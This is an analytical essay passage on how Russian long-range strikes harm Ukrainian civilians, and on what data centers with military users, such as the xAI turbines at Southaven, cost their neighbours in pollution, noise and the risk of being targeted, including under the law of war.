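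Russia greatly increased its use of long-range weapons in June 2025, sending hundreds of them a night in attacks that lasted hours. On 31 July they killed 32 civilians in Kyiv. On 19 November they killed at least 38 in Ternopil, in western Ukraine, including eight children, and ten families lost at least two members each. On 2 July 2026 Russia fired 74 missiles and almost 500 long-range drones, mainly at Kyiv, and killed at least 30 people. In early December UN monitors counted at least 33 killed and 217 injured in three days in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

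Power stations and substations are a second target. Russia resumed large, coordinated strikes on energy facilities in October 2025 and intensified them again in October 2026, when Ukraine had to introduce rolling power cuts across the country. In December 2025, outages lasted for days in several cities in Odesa region. People lost water and heating, could not keep food fresh, and could not use the lifts in tall buildings. In January temperatures fell to minus 15 degrees Celsius. Ukraine has also attacked electricity supplies in occupied territory.

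Casualty counts include little of this harm. Suppose 1,250 people normally die each month in a city of a million, and a month of winter outages raises that number by 3 percent. About 38 more people would die, as many as in the attack on Ternopil, but investigators could not identify which deaths the outages had caused.

Gartzke's prediction that a side unable to win by destroying machines would turn on civilians fits the timing of Russia's attacks on cities only loosely. The front has moved slowly since late 2022, and some of the pressure on cities must come from frustration there. But Russia began its campaign against the power grid in October 2022, while its army was losing ground fast, and it killed civilians in Mariupol when it was still advancing. The great increase in bombardment in June 2025 came after more than two years of deadlock. Russia was also pushing harder on the ground that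 year, so it did not switch from fighting at the front to attacking cities.

Weapons supply explains the timing of Russia's long-range attacks better than deadlock at the front does. Russia could launch hundreds of long-range weapons a night only once its factories made enough of them. In July 2026 it launched at least 429 missiles, more than double June's number, though the front was no more deadlocked than before. Naharnet's *June was deadliest month for Ukraine civilians in over four years* (2026), an AFP report, adds that Russia was exploiting Ukraine's shortage of air-defence missiles. That supports the case for interceptors, because more civilians die when defenders run short of them.

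Deadlock may still explain why Russia wants to attack cities, while its weapon stocks and Ukraine's defences limit how often it can. The casualty figures cannot separate these explanations, because factory output and frustration grew at the same time.

### What would count against the claim

If machine warfare moved harm from soldiers to civilians, soldiers' deaths should fall while civilian deaths rose. The rise in civilian deaths is well documented in Ukraine, but evidence of a fall in soldiers' deaths is missing, and what little is known about their losses suggests a rise. If army records ever show that soldiers' deaths grew by more than 39 percent between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, the civilian share of deaths fell in the year when armies used the most machines. Critics would then have to argue that drones add harm to civilians without reducing harm to soldiers,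 which may be true.

Most missions by Ukraine's ground robots are supply runs that soldiers would otherwise have made. If the robots spare drivers and Russia does not respond by attacking more civilians, at least this form of machine warfare has protected people without moving the danger onto anyone else. Ukrainian units have the records needed to check this, but an army at war has good reasons to keep them secret.

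The effect of air defence on casualties could be tested sooner, since the mission publishes casualties by city and Ukraine's air force announces how many weapons Russia launches. If 100 attack drones aimed at a city with plenty of interceptors caused ten casualties, and 100 aimed at a similar city with few interceptors caused 40, the extra interceptors would have prevented 30 casualties. If the two cities had equal casualties, perhaps because missiles or falling wreckage caused most of them, the best current argument for machine combat, that machines destroying machines spares people, would be much weaker.

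## What data centers with military users cost the people who live beside them

Machine warfare hurts civilians within reach of its weapons, as in Kherson and Kyiv, but it may also burden people far from any front, because armies rent computing from data centers. People who live beside these data centers put up with noise and exhaust in peacetime, and in a war the data centers may become targets. Most data centers would exist without military customers, so only part of this burden can count against machine warfare.

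### Electricity and water

Data centers use about 4 to 5 percent of American electricity. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports an Electric Power Research Institute projection that the share could reach 9 to 17 percent by 2030. When demand grows faster than supply, other customers on the same grid pay more. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of that cost for 2025–26 to data centers. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay some of it directly.

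Virginia has the highest concentration of data centers in the world. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that a state-funded study found they could add $14 to $37 to a household's monthly bill by 2040. In Louisiana, the utility company Entergy had promised that Meta would cover the roughly $20 billion cost of powering its huge data center near Monroe. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that an Entergy executive conceded in October 2026 that ordinary customers might pay part of it. This could happen even if Meta stays for its full 20-year contract, because Entergy would still owe money on some of the power plants. Entergy expects the project to save its other customers $4 billion over two decades, but does not guarantee those savings.

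The national figures for water are less alarming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. But a single center that cools its servers by evaporation can strain a dry town's water supply.

### The turbines at Southaven

Southaven, Mississippi, is just south of Memphis, across the Tennessee border. Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at a data center on the Memphis side called Colossus 2. (SpaceX, another Musk company, bought xAI in 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.) The grid could not deliver enough electricity as soon as xAI wanted it, so the company set up portable gas turbines in Southaven to send power across the border to the data center.

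The company had done much the same in South Memphis, where it ran more than 30 turbines for over a year before receiving a permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. In Southaven it installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, according to a complaint against it by the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the figure of 59 from regulators' emails. The state then counted 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

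Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The NAACP's lawyers say the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year, according to Air Force Times. By November 2026 the alleged total had risen to more than 5,000 tons a year, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. If the later figure covers all 69 turbines, alleged annual emissions per turbine rose only from about 63 tons to 72, so most of the increase comes from the added turbines. Both totals are the plaintiffs' allegations, and neither measures pollution in the air that residents breathe.

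The plant stands near homes, schools and churches (Daly and Condon, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, Associated Press, 2026). About 94 percent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black, according to Stanciuc.

Taylor Logsdon lives nearby in a house she bought for $79,000 about 11 years ago. Gaffney, who visited her, compares the noise to an aircraft constantly taking off. Logsdon's children say it keeps them awake at night. With a mortgage of roughly $500 a month and a husband who makes $21 an hour in landscaping, she does not believe the family could afford to move. In June 2026 three residents filed a class action over the constant noise, which they say harms their property values and quality of life, according to WCBI's *Class action lawsuit filed over xAI facility noise in Southaven* (2026). The companies answered that several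 of the claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

The company built a $7 million sound wall, which Gaffney found did little. It agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026), and had shut off 11 by the end of August (SuperTalk Mississippi, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*, 2026).

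A permanent gas plant should replace them early in 2027, according to Our Tupelo. The state approved 41 turbines for the plant in March 2026, three weeks after a contentious public hearing, and the NAACP and two other groups appealed. The groups argue that the permit relies on faulty data that understate the pollution, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by SELC, the environmental law group that represents them.

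Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, says residents will not face rate increases from the surging demand because the company generates its own power, according to WSOC-TV. Entergy's customers in Louisiana might agree that this is an advantage. But it spares many electricity customers a small cost by putting a larger burden on the people who live within a few miles of the turbines.

### How much of this comes from war

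In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn statement in the NAACP's lawsuit that Grok, working through Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. The statement accompanies the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). Air Force Times points out that Stanley did not explain what Grok did in those strikes.

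Revenue gives one rough measure of the military share. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 1,775 megawatts would bring in $18 billion to $21 billion a year, and the whole Pentagon contract would equal about 1 percent of one year's revenue. The share would be smaller if the contract ran for several years, and larger if the company had other, undisclosed military contracts.

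Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 20,000 times Maven's rate. The top-secret network probably runs on isolated servers, so its daily work may use no power from Southaven. Stanley's argument concerned training. He said that if the turbines stopped, the company would lose capacity to develop later versions of Grok, including the government's.

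Training is hard to divide between users because the same work can improve both the public chatbot and the military version, so a better test is whether the turbines would be there without the Pentagon. They almost certainly would. The Pentagon contract is worth at most 1 percent of the $20 billion the company is investing in Mississippi. SpaceX also expects to build about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, according to the market analysis *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). That is more than seven times the capacity of the Southaven turbines.

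So military use seems to account for a small share of Southaven's exhaust, and its share of exhaust from data centers in general is unknown. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary public cloud and separate networks that are not connected to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is. Many of the machines now used in combat don't need a large data center. People steer Ukraine's ground robots, and the AI-guided drone that hit the gas station in Zaporizhzhia carried its own small computer.

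The military connection has mattered much more in court. The Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the NAACP's case, saying the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. It argued that the Clean Air Act lets private groups sue over pollution only if the federal government does not object, and that courts may not review the government's reasons for objecting. A lawyer at Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP alongside SELC, told Air Force Times that the case was not about national security and that the government was protecting wealthy corporations.

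The judge refused the request in October (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). By the start of November, the judge had also rejected the company's own attempt to end the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If the government had won, the stated reason for ending a challenge to all of the exhaust would have been a customer that probably accounts for about 1 percent of the revenue.

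### Data centers on military land

The military share is not yet public even for data centers on the armed forces' own land, where it should be easier to see. In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to build a data center at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center operator CyrusOne to build one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases will run for 50 years and that the companies expect to invest billions of dollars in each project. The companies will pay for construction and operation, at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

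In return, the Army will get computing power. The developers may sell any surplus commercially, but the two sides had not announced key terms, according to Truthout. Depending on those terms, a center on an Army base could mainly serve the Army or commercial customers.

The Air Force has offered about 3,100 acres at five bases for projects of at least 100 megawatts each, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. CoStar, a property data company, estimates that a center of that size uses roughly as much power as 100,000 households. Five centers of the minimum size would need 500 megawatts, less than a third of the capacity of the turbines in Southaven.

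Nieberg also found contracting documents for two more Army sites, at Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where some parcels are within half a mile of civilian housing. The Army asked bidders to describe how they would assess local sentiment and the risk of opposition. Such opposition has delayed or cancelled nearly $64 billion of data center projects across the country, by one count that Nieberg cites.

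### Living beside a possible target

A data center that serves an army can become a military objective, and attackers struck Amazon centers in 2026. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that an enemy may target centers used solely or primarily for military work, including those that support the Pentagon's main cloud contract.

People can sometimes find out whether they live near a data center with military users. Microsoft has disclosed that its regions reserved for the Pentagon run from data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in Northern Virginia. Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon does not publish where its own are. Where a center mixes military and civilian work, even the cloud company may not know what its customers are running, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz.

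An enemy could use the American government's motion in the Southaven case to help argue that the data centers behind Grok are military targets. In it, the government quotes Stanley's claim that Grok's continued operation "is a matter of paramount national security", and says that the turbines power those data centers. Kalpouzos thinks that using a center to train a model for current military operations could make it targetable. But destroying Colossus 2 might only delay next year's Grok while the version on the Pentagon's networks kept running, and that advantage may be too remote to justify an attack.

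The danger of attack is probably very small compared with the ordinary burdens of living beside a data center. Suppose that an enemy has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of attacking a particular American data center, and that an attack would kill 20 neighbours. On average, that is one death every 500 years. If exhaust from the center's turbines hastened one death every five years, it would do 100 times as much harm. These figures are invented, and a neighbour of a data center in the Emirates would now assume a much higher chance of attack.

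### Article 58 of Additional Protocol I

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I sets out a state's duty to protect its own civilians from attack. The parties to a conflict must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians away from military objectives, avoid locating such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The United States, Iran and Israel have not, but the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concluded that every state in an international war must, as far as feasible, avoid locating military objectives near dense populations. The Pentagon's law of war manual says more loosely that a side subject to attack should take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

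This duty only partly protects a data center's neighbours. Because the duty covers only what is "feasible", a government can consider cost and military need, and so can argue that no other site had enough electricity. Article 58 is also addressed to parties to a conflict, and a government at peace is not yet one. In its commentary, the ICRC urges governments to think about siting even in peacetime, which is sensible because a data center can't be moved once an attack has begun. Nor does the article require a government to tell residents what is in the building next door. If a government does break the rule, its enemy must still take the neighbours' expected deaths into account before attacking.

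A center at Dugway, in the Utah desert, would easily satisfy the rule. Fort Bliss adjoins El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, so a center there might not, depending on where on the base it stands. Building on bases would help separate military computing systems from those of hospitals and banks, but less so if developers sold their spare capacity to civilian customers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that sharing commercial systems could raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or increases the harm to civilians.

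### Risk without consent

The moral complaint is broader than the law because it also covers burdens that no enemy causes, such as the turbine exhaust that people living nearby did not agree to. People near a center with a secret military customer also cannot agree to a danger they don't know about.

Requiring consent from every person exposed would be too strict. Driving would end if drivers needed permission from each pedestrian they endanger. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most of them endanger others in turn when they drive. The Logsdons benefit from national defence, and perhaps from chatbots, but people in quieter neighbourhoods get the same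 benefits without living beside the turbines.

The argument that citizens consent through elections is weak in Southaven, because neighbours on the Tennessee side of the state line cannot vote in Mississippi, where the regulator decided that the turbines needed no permit and the governor defends the plant. Local officials also give residents little information. Harress reports that the Mississippi Independent asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator about plans for another data center in the city, and none of them provided answers. Musk later announced two. Communities elsewhere in the country that voted on data center projects on 3 November 2026 overwhelmingly rejected them.

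Secrecy about military customers has a better justification, since a public list of the buildings armies use would help an enemy choose targets. That justification is less convincing now that Iran has struck Amazon's centers without publicly showing that any army was using them. An enemy willing to attack a center because of who owns it gains little from the list, while secrecy denies the neighbours the chance to object, move or build a shelter. A reasonable compromise would be to tell a town whether a proposed center will have any military customer, without saying what the work is, so that the town can weigh the danger before approving the building.

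### A fair share of the burden of defence

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people who benefit from a joint undertaking owe the others a fair share of its burdens. National defence is a joint undertaking. Taxpayers across the United States share the cost of the Pentagon's contract with xAI, but the people near the turbines also lose sleep and breathe polluted air.

Defenders of such projects answer that host communities get jobs and tax revenue. Governor Reeves writes that the company's $20 billion investment will create thousands of jobs, Our Tupelo reports. According to Harress, the broader Southaven development should include six data centers and generate 100 jobs. Both may be right if Reeves is counting construction workers. But 100 permanent jobs would mean $200 million of investment per job, and many data center projects in Mississippi come with large tax incentives, some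 lasting decades, that reduce what the public gets back. The tax revenue also may not go to the people who hear the noise, since Colossus 2 is in Memphis and a family in Southaven gets no share of Tennessee's taxes.

Compensation could resolve much of the complaint, and it looks affordable. At Cleanview's rate, 1 percent of a year's revenue from 1,775 megawatts would be about $180 million, enough to buy 900 houses at $200,000 each. The company could therefore offer a good price to every family that wanted to leave. Families who chose to stay would then have accepted the noise, which the Logsdons have not.

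The other reply is that people have always lived beside military bases and arms factories. Towns near bases often fight to keep them open, and few people think that a country wrongs a town merely by putting an airfield beside it. During the Cold War the United States clustered its nuclear missiles in the thinly populated Upper Midwest, partly so that a Soviet attack would fall there instead of on cities. The Intercept recalls that this arrangement was nicknamed the "nuclear sponge" and suggests that the spread of data centers may revive the same anxieties.

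This reply shows that a fair system of defence can place unequal risks on people, but neighbours of bases have two advantages over neighbours of data centers. An airfield brings thousands of soldiers who spend money in the town, and anyone buying a house nearby can see the airfield. Logsdon, by contrast, bought her house about a decade before the turbines came. The country at least chose empty land for its missile fields, whereas companies choose data center sites mainly by how quickly they can get power.

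Responsibility for the two kinds of burden also divides differently between military and civilian users. If the military accounts for 1 percent of a center's work, it is fair to attribute 1 percent of the exhaust to it and the rest to the company's other customers. But even a 1 percent share can make the whole building a target, so the military should be held responsible for nearly all of the added risk of attack, however few servers it rents.
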